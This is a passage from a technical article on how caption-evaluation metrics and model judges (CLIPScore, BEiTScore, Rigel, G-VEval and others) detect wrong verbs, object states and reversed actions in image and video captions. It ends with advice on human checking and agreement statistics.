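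Ahmadi and Agrawal's other experiments fit this account. Sentences listing three objects from the picture got a higher average CLIPScore than sentences listing one, even after the researchers shuffled the words in the longer sentences. For a picture of brown grass with a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.74, while the correct "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.41. (They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.) CLIPScore also ranked a negated sentence above the true one in 41 per cent of cases, so it is a poor way to tell "the refrigerator is open" from "the refrigerator is not open".

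Wrong answers that a model had actually given were even harder. In 38,383 pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, CLIPScore failed to prefer the correct one 46 per cent of the time. People failed in 15 per cent of a sample of 2,000 pairs. The researchers' check found that about one in ten of the supposedly wrong answers were right, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

Reference-free scores can be more sensitive to word order than this. The third score in the study, UMIC, failed on only 9 per cent of the shuffled sentences. It uses a model that processes the picture and the words together, and its developers trained it to tell reference captions from false captions that closely resemble them.

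Winoground, a hand-made test, comes closest to the knife captions. Each item has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order. In *BEiTScore*'s comparison, CLIPScore chose the right caption for both pictures in 35.5 per cent of items, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 89.5 per cent for people. It made all four choices correctly, the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption, in only 8.5 per cent of items, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

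### Tests on verbs

Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, built SVO-Probes to compare how well models understand verbs and nouns. For each triplet of subject, verb and object, such as girl, lie and grass, they found a picture that matched it and a second in which one of the three differed, such as a girl sitting on grass. Workers wrote a sentence for the first picture, and others confirmed that it didn't fit the second. The collection has 421 verbs and more than 48,000 picture-sentence pairs.

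The models they tested belong to an older family than CLIP and had to accept or reject each pair. The main model was right 73.4 per cent of the time on objects, 67.0 per cent on subjects and 60.8 per cent on verbs. When only the verb was wrong, it rejected just 27.8 per cent of the pairs.

Training the same model on COCO captions, which people had written for the pictures, doubled that last figure to 55.5 per cent, but the model then also rejected more true pairs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspect that training on web texts, which often fit their pictures only loosely, leads a model to accept loose matches, and CLIP also learned from such texts.

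CLIP does better on SVO-Probes, although it is still weakest on verbs. In *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities*, Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká (2025) gave CLIP one caption and two pictures and counted how often the right picture had the higher cosine similarity to the caption. They ran this test on the part of SVO-Probes whose pictures were still available and on ComVG, a similar dataset. They also tested BLIP-2, a later model with an additional stage of training.

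| Model and test | Subject differs (%) | Verb or relation differs (%) | Object differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, SVO-Probes | 87.5 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| CLIP, ComVG | 88.6 | 68.5 | 93.9 |
| BLIP-2, SVO-Probes | 92.8 | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| BLIP-2, ComVG | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The margins can be tiny even when only an object differs. For the caption "A man is holding a sign", CLIP gave the right picture a cosine similarity of 0.2112 and a picture of a man holding glasses 0.2123.

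A caption score has the opposite task of comparing two captions of one picture. *BEiTScore* also reports results for this task, from a set of tests called VALSE. CLIPScore scored the true caption higher in 82.3 per cent of pairs when the false one had a different action, and in 89.0 per cent when it had a different noun. When the false caption swapped the person acting with the person acted upon, CLIPScore scored the true caption higher in only 59.8 per cent of pairs.

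So CLIPScore often gives a lower score to the caption with the wrong verb when the two captions are otherwise identical. The small average differences that Yao and colleagues found are compatible with this. CLIPScore is much less reliable when the captions differ in who did what to whom.

### Tests on object states

In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 25,735 frames from how-to videos, showing 44 kinds of object in 96 states. For each frame, a model chose among ten descriptions, such as "whole apple" and "peeled apple". They counted the object as correct if the chosen description named it, and the state as correct only if the whole description was right.

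CLIP named the right object in 91.8 per cent of cases and the right state in 61.4 per cent. The researchers then added close alternatives for the same object, such as "an apple that is cut" and "an apple that is peeled" for a whole apple. CLIP still named the right object in 92.5 per cent of cases, but its accuracy on states fell to 40.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Larger models were only somewhat better. On 1,736 frames whose labels people had checked, CLIP got 46.3 per cent of the states right in the harder version. SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, got 57.2 per cent, and FLAVA, which represents parts of the picture separately, got 62.0 per cent.

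A possible explanation is that CLIP detects the state somewhere in the scene but doesn't connect it with the object. Newman and colleagues tested this by cropping pictures to single objects. Cropping almost completely solved a related problem, matching colours to shapes. CLIP's accuracy on distinctions such as a red cube and a blue sphere versus a blue cube and a red sphere rose from 31.4 to 96.5 per cent on new combinations. Cropping made almost no difference on object states.

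Part of the problem seems to be the text vectors. Newman and colleagues plotted them and found that descriptions clustered by object, with different states of the same object very close together. If "melted chocolate" and "solid chocolate" have nearly the same vector, they will get similar scores with any picture.

The frames show only changes that can't be undone, such as slicing or melting, so these results don't directly cover open and closed doors. Those states may well be at least as hard to tell apart, since a slightly open refrigerator can differ from a closed one by only a narrow gap, while a sliced apple looks different all over.

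### Video and the loss of direction

CLIP takes single pictures, so a video score has to combine many frames. EMScore, published in 2022, does this at two levels. The coarse level averages the vectors of all the frames and compares the result with the vector of the caption. The fine level matches each frame with its most similar word and each word with its most similar frame. The final score is the average of the two levels. FactVC, from 2023, more narrowly measures whether a caption agrees with the facts in the video.

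Averaging discards the order of the frames. If the frames have the vectors v₁ to v_T, their average is:

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T

The average over frames doesn't depend on their order, so it is the same when a clip is played backwards. The best match between a word and a frame doesn't depend on order either.

A clip of a man closing a refrigerator shows him opening it when played backwards. Because EMScore ignores the order of frames, it gives the "closing" caption the same score for both clips, and does the same for the "opening" caption. Whichever caption scores higher is right for one clip and wrong for the other. On such pairs, any score that ignores order picks the right caption exactly half the time, however good its picture model is.

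Real clips of opening and closing aren't perfect reversals of each other, and other clues, such as a man already holding the milk, may help tell them apart. But the score would then depend on what usually accompanies the action instead of the movement of the door. The average also mixes frames from before and after the change, so a caption that says the refrigerator ends up open can match the early frames of a clip that ends with it closed.

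*Rigel* compares several video scores with human judgements. VATEX-EVAL contains ratings of whole captions. ActivityNet-Fact and YouCook2-Fact contain judgements of factual accuracy, and the comparison uses those for whole paragraphs. ActivityNet-FOIL applies the idea of FOIL to video. None of the scores in the table used references.

| Score | VATEX-EVAL (τ) | ActivityNet-Fact (Pearson) | YouCook2-Fact (Pearson) | ActivityNet-FOIL (%) |
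|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 0.232 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 89.5 |
| PAC-S | 0.251 | 0.332 | 0.312 | 90.1 |
| FactVC | – | 0.462 | 0.408 | – |
| Rigel | 0.421 | 0.636 | 0.550 | 96.2 |

EMScore detected nearly nine in ten of the planted errors in ActivityNet-FOIL, but its scores correlated only weakly with human judgments of factual accuracy. Adding human-written reference captions raised the correlation on ActivityNet-Fact from 0.253 to 0.427, so the references evidently contain information that is missed when captions are compared only with video frames. The table doesn't separate errors in actions from other errors, and none of the four tests is built around reversed actions.

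### Scores trained on human ratings

CLIPScore uses CLIP as it is. Newer scores are trained further, usually on captions that people have rated. Polos and Pearl were both trained on such ratings, but only Pearl can work without reference captions.

Rigel starts from a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. Such a model normally chooses its next word from a vocabulary of about 100,000, which is an indirect way to give a grade from 1 to 5. Rigel's developers therefore replaced that final step with a small network that outputs only the five grades, then trained the model on 296,149 image samples and 13,262 video samples.

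The following results come from *Rigel*. Polos used the reference captions, and the other scores did not.

| Score | Flickr8k-Expert (τ) | Composite (τ) | FOIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.512 | 0.538 | 87.2 |
| PAC-S | 0.543 | 0.557 | 89.9 |
| Polos | 0.564 | 0.576 | 95.4 |
| Pearl | 0.566 | 0.584 | 96.7 |
| Rigel | 0.599 | 0.643 | 98.7 |

The progress is real, and Rigel has nearly solved the detection of wrong nouns. But none of the three columns tests verbs separately.

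A score trained on human ratings can also end up as lenient as the raters. Rigel gave 0.74 to the caption that wrongly said a girl was jumping, and the paper counts this as a success because it was close to the average human rating of 0.63. A developer trying to catch false actions would want a much lower score.

BEiTScore is the only one of these newer scores for which the papers discussed here report results on wrong verbs. Like UMIC, it processes the picture and the caption together. It was first trained to choose between a true caption and a false one. Its developers used a language model to write many of the false captions, including about 119,000 with wrong action verbs and about as many with swapped roles. They added shuffled captions to discourage the bag-of-words shortcut. BEiTScore was then trained on human ratings.

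They also trained a version on the ratings alone. The table compares the larger versions of both with CLIPScore, which here uses a larger CLIP. The long captions come from the developers' own benchmark.

| Test | CLIPScore | BEiTScore, ratings only | BEiTScore, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert (τ) | 0.547 | 0.578 | 0.602 |
| VALSE, action replaced (%) | 85.2 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| VALSE, roles exchanged (%) | 62.6 | 90.3 | 93.9 |
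| Long captions, action replaced (%) | 0.0 | 66.4 | 95.4 |
| Long captions, roles exchanged (%) | 0.0 | 59.2 | 81.8 |

CLIPScore got zeros on these long captions because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every error comes later. The true and false captions therefore got identical scores, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. The zeros don't show how well CLIPScore detects wrong verbs. CLIPScore also ignores everything past the 77th token in the long descriptions that current models write.

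A first stage of training on false captions hardly changed BEiTScore's agreement with human ratings, but it raised accuracy on wrong verbs in long captions from 66.4 to 95.4 per cent. *BEiTScore* notes that such ratings "predominantly emphasize global alignment with relatively short captions", so a developer who relied on them would have seen little reason to include that stage.

The 95.4 per cent still needs some caution because, although a different language model wrote the false captions for the test, its instructions closely resembled those used for the training data. On VALSE, which the developers didn't create, BEiTScore was only 1.5 points better than CLIPScore at detecting a replaced action. Its advantage there comes mainly from recognising exchanged roles.

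Even that advantage may partly reflect common sense. The instructions for swapping roles include examples such as changing "The apple is on the table" to "The table is on the apple". A model can reject many such captions without using the picture, just as it could reject a caption in which a room walks into a man. It can't reject the swapped knife caption this way, because either person could plausibly hand the knife to the other.

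BEiTScore is also better at comparing two captions of one picture than at judging a caption on its own. When the developers pooled the long captions of all pictures, the AUC for wrong actions was 0.718, so a true caption scored higher than a false one about 72 times in 100. The man on the train has only one caption of his refrigerator, so he can't compare two.

Object states remain largely untested. The false captions for BEiTScore include changed adjectives, some of which may change "open drawer" to "closed drawer", but the results combine these with changed nouns, colours and materials. The model also takes one picture at a time, so its results on action verbs cannot show whether it would detect a reversed action in a video.

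## Checking claims one by one with questions and model judges

BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore each give a caption a single number, so a caption with the right nouns can score well even when its verb is wrong. Claim-level scoring prevents this because an evaluator splits the caption into single claims, marks each one true, false or missing, and reports the results for actions and object states separately.

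### A form for the test captions

A simple form has four fields: agent, action, object and end state. For the refrigerator clip, the correct entries are "man", "closing", "refrigerator door" and "closed". The action field should list every correct verb, such as "closing", "shutting" and "pushing shut".

The table shows the marks for the five test captions and for a sixth, vague caption of the refrigerator clip. For the knife, the end state is who holds it afterwards.

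| Candidate | Agent | Action | Object | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man is opening the door of the white refrigerator | true | false | true | false |
| the man is shutting the door of the white refrigerator | true | true | true | true |
| someone shuts the fridge | missing | true | true | true |
| the man walks away and leaves the kitchen drawer closed | true | true | true | false |
| the man hands the knife to the woman | false | true | true | false |
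| the man is at the door of the white refrigerator | true | missing | true | missing |

The "opening" caption gets two marks of "false" and the "shutting" caption gets none, although BLEU and CIDEr scored them the same. "Someone shuts the fridge" lacks only the detail that the person is a man. The vague caption contains nothing false, but the form shows that it omits the action and the end state.

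Over a whole test set, each field gets its own precision and recall. If T, F and M are the numbers of true, false and missing marks in a field:

precision = T / (T + F)

recall = T / (T + F + M)

For the six captions, the action field has four true marks, one false and one missing, so its precision is 0.80 and its recall 0.67. The end-state field has two true, three false and one missing, so its precision is 0.40 and its recall 0.33. Pooling all 24 marks would give a precision of 0.76 and hide how often the end states are wrong.

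The action in the knife caption is marked true because someone does hand over a knife. A developer who reported only verb accuracy would therefore miss that the caption swaps the roles. A stricter count includes an action only if the agent, action and object are all true, and only two of the six captions pass.

A wrong verb counts the same on the form however long the caption is, whereas its effect on a BLEU score depends on the caption's length. For still pictures, the form also needs a "cannot tell" mark, because a caption may say a door is "closing" when the picture shows only that it is half open.

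The form covers only the events that someone entered on it, so it misses false additions, such as a caption saying that the man then locks the refrigerator. To find such errors, the evaluator also has to list the candidate caption's claims and check them against the clip. Doing all this by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it with questions, event lists and model judges.

### Questions answered from the caption alone

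In *CaptionQA*, Yang and colleagues test whether a caption can replace its picture. A model captions the picture, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers multiple-choice questions about the picture using only the caption. The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 pictures, or about 50 per picture. Qwen2.5-72B can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", except on yes-or-no questions.

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a question has K real options, "cannot answer" scores:

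1/K + 0.05

With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a reader would average by guessing. Suppose the question is what the man is doing to the refrigerator door, and the options are closing, opening, cleaning and repairing it. With a competent reader, "shutting" and "someone shuts the fridge" both earn 1, the vague caption earns 0.30 and the "opening" caption earns 0, which is the right order for the man on the train.

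Three OpenAI models wrote the questions from a list of facts that people might need in each field of use. Verbs can often be guessed from common sense, so Yang and colleagues had a language model try each question ten times without the picture, and discarded questions it answered correctly more often than a threshold set slightly above chance. GPT-5, which had also written questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rest against the pictures, and people fixed or removed the doubtful ones. In a sample of 50 questions for robots, 95 per cent were correct after this check, up from 86 per cent.

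The questions for robots cover 200 pictures, including frames from first-person video and robot recordings. They ask about object states, contact (such as a robot holding a bottle), and outcomes (such as whether an object ended up in the bin). The table gives averages over all the models tested, which wrote their captions in response to the prompt "Describe this image in detail."

| Category | Includes | Score (%) | Reader chose "cannot answer" (%) |
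|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and task context | actions in progress or completed, task outcomes | 82.5 | 18.1 |
| Scene dynamics | motion, order of actions | 70.1 | 24.1 |
| Perception | object states, contact, colour, material, position | 65.3 | 36.7 |

The captions evidently conveyed the task better than the details of the objects. But the 65.3 per cent score covers colours, sizes and positions as well as states. Each question has a label for the kind of fact it tests, so a developer could calculate a separate score for states.

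GPT-5 scored close to 98 per cent on the full benchmark when it could see the pictures. When the reader had only the model's caption, the score on the robot pictures dropped by 13.8 points for GPT-5 and 29.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may lose less. A more lasting result is that recognising a fact when asked is a different skill from mentioning it unasked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker captioner LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they could see the pictures, but 17.2 points apart when the reader had only their captions.

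Telling a captioner what to mention doesn't necessarily help. When Yang and colleagues listed the wanted facts in the prompt, scores were lower in 23 of the 25 categories than when they simply asked for a very long caption. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a questionnaire and gave less information. Very short captions also did badly, leaving the reader unable to answer 73.7 per cent of the perception questions about robot pictures.

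The method has some weaknesses in checking states. A yes-or-no question such as "Is the door open?" has no "cannot answer" option, so a caption that never mentions the door will still earn the point about half the time. The reader also guesses occasionally. Given no caption, it should always have chosen "cannot answer", but it did so 92.6 per cent of the time. Because the benchmark uses still images, its questions can cover whether a door is open but rarely whether someone is opening or closing it.

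### Matching events and counting contradictions

For video, an evaluator can check lists of events instead of writing questions. ByteDance researchers took this approach in 2024 with DREAM-1K, a test of 1,000 short clips with detailed human descriptions. Their scoring method, AutoDQ, uses a language model to extract the events from the candidate and the reference, then check each list against the other text. Precision is the share of the candidate's events that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's events that the candidate supports.

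Suppose the reference is "the man takes out the milk, closes the refrigerator and leaves the kitchen", which contains three events. The candidate "the man takes out the milk and opens the refrigerator" contains two, and the reference supports one of them. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, for an F-score of 0.40. The shorter caption "the man takes out the milk" has a precision of 1 and the same recall, for an F-score of 0.50, so omitting the refrigerator lowers the score less than describing it incorrectly.

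This catches invented events, which the form misses, because they lower precision. But a true event that the reference writer left out lowers precision just as much. The check can also miss states, because the model may not list a condition such as "the drawer is open" as an event.

*Looking One Step Ahead* (2026), which presents a system for describing how an object's state changes in a video, uses a narrower measure, the share of captions with at least one contradiction. A language model extracts the explicit facts from each reference, and a judge looks for claims in the caption that are incompatible with them. The fact and the claim must concern the same object and the same stretch of time. Omissions, extra details and doubtful cases don't count as contradictions.

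This measure counts "opening" as a contradiction if the reference has "closing", and it doesn't penalize true extra details. A captioner could get a perfect result by writing almost nothing, so the count should be paired with a measure that rewards content. *Looking One Step Ahead* accepts a change to the system's instructions only if a caption-quality score rises by a set margin and contradictions don't increase. It still reports BLEU and ROUGE for its main comparison on OSCaR, the collection of object-state captions. BLEU rises from 8.8 to 10.6 for the largest model, but that is weak evidence about whether the states are right.

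### Model judges that grade captions

A model judge can also grade a caption directly. Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grade captions from 0 to 100. The judge gets criteria and a list of steps, writes out its reasons, and then gives a number. Tong and colleagues don't use that number directly. They take the average of all possible grades i, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model assigns to each:

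grade = Σ i · p(i)

The judge can work from the references, the picture or both. On Flickr8k-Expert, it reached a Kendall's τ of 0.597 with the picture alone and 0.586 with the references alone, compared with 0.308 for BLEU-4. These results were strong for their time, but Rigel now does slightly better with a far smaller model.

The agreement also depended on the judge's instructions. When the judge read only references and didn't have to give reasons, τ fell from 0.586 to 0.269. Two teams using the same judge with different prompts may therefore get results of very different quality.

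Tong and colleagues collected separate human grades of video captions for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance. But the accuracy grade combines "entities and actions", so correctly naming the man and the refrigerator can make up for a wrong verb.

For *4D-Bench*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected five human captions for each of 580 animated 3D objects. GPT-4o compared each model's caption with the human ones and graded it separately for appearance and actions, each from 0 to 5, accepting synonyms and paraphrases.

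LLaVA-OneVision-72B had the highest BLEU-4 of the 14 models, 16.1, above the 14.1 for human captions. But the judge graded its descriptions of actions only 2.27, compared with 3.88 for human captions. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between BLEU-4 and the action grade was 0.08, so BLEU-4 was almost useless for finding the models that described actions well.

However, the examples in the grading instructions lead the judge to treat a missing action as worse than a false one. In one example, a puppy wags its tail, but the caption says that the dog "remains stationary throughout the scene". The recommended action grade is 2. In another, a turtle swims, and the caption describes the turtle but mentions no action, so it gets 0. This ranking makes the separate action grade less useful, because a false action is worse than a missing one for a blind cook or a robot.

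*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also compares states before and after an action, but it grades generated videos of robot tasks rather than captions. GPT-4o describes the initial state, the process and the final state in both the generated video and a real recording of the task, and a vision-language model grades how well the descriptions match. GPT-4o also checks separately whether the generated video shows the right actions on the right objects in the right order.

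The two grades can differ greatly. The video generator Kling scored 81.9 out of 100 for matching descriptions but 0.25 for the sequence of actions. In an example that Fan and colleagues show, its robot doesn't move. All nine generators scored between 79 and 89 on the descriptions, but between 0.25 and 63 on the sequence. Every generated video starts from the first frame of the real one, so much of the description probably matches whatever the robot does next. A caption grade that combines the setting, the objects and the outcome is likely to be just as lenient.

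Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between their overall score and human ratings. That score also includes picture quality and physical realism, so the correlation isn't evidence that the judge grades actions reliably.

### Judges with and without the video

A model judge that checks captions only against references has a fairly easy task. It has to treat "shutting" as equivalent to "closing" and "opening" as different, which current language models do well. But it can't detect an error in the reference, and it may penalise true details that the reference lacks.

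In an example from Tong and colleagues, the caption is "A man scales a rock in the forest", but none of the references mentions a forest. People gave the caption 0.8 out of 1. The judge gave it 0.56 when comparing it with the references and 0.83 when comparing it with the picture. *4D-Bench* probably also penalizes correct details that the references leave out, since even human captions got only 3.88 out of 5 for actions when its judge compared them with other people's captions.

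A judge that sees the video can credit such details and catch mistakes in the references if it recognises what happens. The judge in *G-VEval* saw the first, middle and last frames of each clip. Three frames in order can show a refrigerator door closing slowly, but they can miss a hand that briefly opens and shuts a drawer.

On clips under 10 seconds long, this judge's agreement with human accuracy grades was 0.553 with only the three frames, 0.604 with only the references and 0.614 with both. On still pictures, it had done slightly better with the picture than with the references. The difference suggests that people noticed some things in the clips that weren't in the three frames.

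More recent models can take in whole clips, but that hasn't solved the problem. In the Deccan AI study, the judge that watched the video had an AUC of only 0.558.

For actions and states, the safest method is therefore to have people check a form against the video once per clip, then have a judge compare captions with the form. The judge only has to compare text. Because the form may leave out some events, a person or a second judge that sees the video still has to check the captions for invented events.

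### How reliable a judge's grades are

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language judges on 5,717 answers to questions about pictures, covering 14 kinds of task. One person had graded each answer from 1 to 5. The judges matched the person's grade in 32 to 34 per cent of cases and differed from it by at least two points in 24 to 30 per cent.

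All three judges graded the worst answers too high. Answers the person had graded 1 averaged 2.7 from LLaVA-Critic-7B, 3.0 from Phi-4 and 1.9 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this is unavoidable, since any error on the lowest grade has to be upward. Even so, a judge that gives a 3 to an answer a person graded 1 is a poor way to find false captions.

The judges' confidence was not a useful guide to their accuracy. Gemini put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single grade in 83 per cent of cases, but it matched the person's grade in only 32 per cent.

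Kumar and colleagues expressed this uncertainty with conformal prediction. They used half of the human grades to measure how far off a judge tends to be, then gave each new grade a range that should contain the human grade 90 per cent of the time. For LLaVA-Critic, the average range was 3.05 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points, so a grade of 3 from the judge could correspond to a human grade anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.5.

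The ranges could be wide even where the judge put answers in roughly the right order. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation with the human grades, 0.51, but its average range was 3.08 points. The paper's title refers to this pattern, but "can rank" somewhat overstates the judges' ability, since their correlations with the human grades over all the tasks were between 0.30 and 0.46.

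The same judge did far better on Polaris, the large collection of caption ratings. The judge's grades matched the human ones exactly in 80.9 per cent of cases, and the average range shrank to 0.68 points. Polaris has only one task, and its human grades average several people's opinions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed to the improvement. Model size evidently wasn't decisive, since Phi-4, twice as large, had a correlation of only 0.13 on the same captions.

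These results support using model judges to grade ordinary captions, if someone has tested the particular judge on that kind of caption. But the Polaris raters mainly rewarded correct objects, so the results don't show that the judge notices a reversed action.

Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing two answers directly when the ranges are wide. That works for choosing between captioners, but the better of two captions may still be false. For a single caption, it makes more sense to ask the judge about one field at a time, such as whether the door ends up open, closed or out of view. Each answer is then right or wrong, so people can count how often the judge errs.

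### Shared blind spots

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the captioner. Suppose a captioner gets the direction of a door wrong in 20 of 100 clips, and a judge that watches the clips also gets 20 wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the captioner's, it catches 16 of the 20 false captions and wrongly rejects 16 of the 80 true ones. If both go wrong on the same 20 clips, the judge agrees with every caption, and the captioner's measured accuracy is 100 per cent.

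Models are likely to make the same mistakes when they rely on what usually happens. *4D-Bench* includes an animation in which a ball rolls into a downward-facing hole and then rolls back out. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models all answered a question about it wrongly. In *CaptionQA*, none of the models' captions led to the right answer about whether the canopy over a scooter was open or closed. These are single examples and the models are old, but the weakness at telling forward from reversed video supports the same conclusion.

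Using several judges may not help much if they all share the same weakness. When Kumar and colleagues combined the outputs of their three judges, the ranges were wider than with Gemini alone, apparently because the weaker judges added noise.

A judge may also favour captions written in its own style, so Zhu and colleagues print GPT-4o's grades for its own captions in grey. A judge from another model family reduces this risk, but models from different families can still share an expectation about doors.

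### What to ask people

People are still needed to find out how often a judge is wrong. Suppose they check a sample and find that the judge flags 70 per cent of false actions and 10 per cent of true ones. If it flags 22 per cent of all actions in the full test set, the actual share of false actions, p, follows from:

0.22 = 0.70p + 0.10(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.20. The correction holds only for the captioner and the kind of video in the sample. A new captioner from the same model family as the judge may make exactly the mistakes the judge fails to detect. People should therefore check a new sample whenever the captioner, the judge or the type of footage changes. They should also check more captions where direction matters, where the action is brief, or where a false caption could hurt someone.

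The checkers should watch the clip and fill in the form before they read any caption, because a fluent caption can influence what they think they see. *Looking One Step Ahead* uses the same precaution for a model. To check a drawer, the system prompts the model to report how far the drawer is currently extended, not whether it is opening. When the system rechecks an unclear image, it doesn't show the model the earlier claim. Questions for human checkers should be just as neutral.

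Checkers then need a fixed list of errors, with more detail than Deccan AI's single label for factual errors. For actions and states, the list could contain:

- wrong action, including a reversed one
- wrong agent or recipient
- wrong object
- wrong end state
- action missing
- end state missing
- event that doesn't happen
- cannot tell from the clip

The form should have separate fields for action and end state, and the checker should accept any verb that fits. If a caption uses a correct verb that isn't on the form, the checker adds it, and every other caption of the clip that uses it also gets credit. The checker should go through long captions one short stretch of video at a time, since annotators reported more errors that way. Fluency and general coverage can get a separate overall grade, as in THumB.

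A few hundred captions are enough for a rough estimate of a captioner's error rate. If 10 per cent of 400 randomly chosen captions have a wrong action, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a poor captioner, but not to distinguish between two captioners whose error rates are 9 and 11 per cent.

Two people should mark part of the sample without seeing each other's answers. Deccan AI's study couldn't measure independent agreement because its reviewers could see the first verdicts, very few of which they changed. Raw percent agreement is misleading when errors are rare. If two checkers each flag 5 of 100 captions but never the same one, they agree on 90 captions but on none of the errors. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so Cohen's κ is slightly below zero. Developers should therefore report κ, separately for the action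 and end-state fields, and have a third person watch the clips on which the two checkers disagree.
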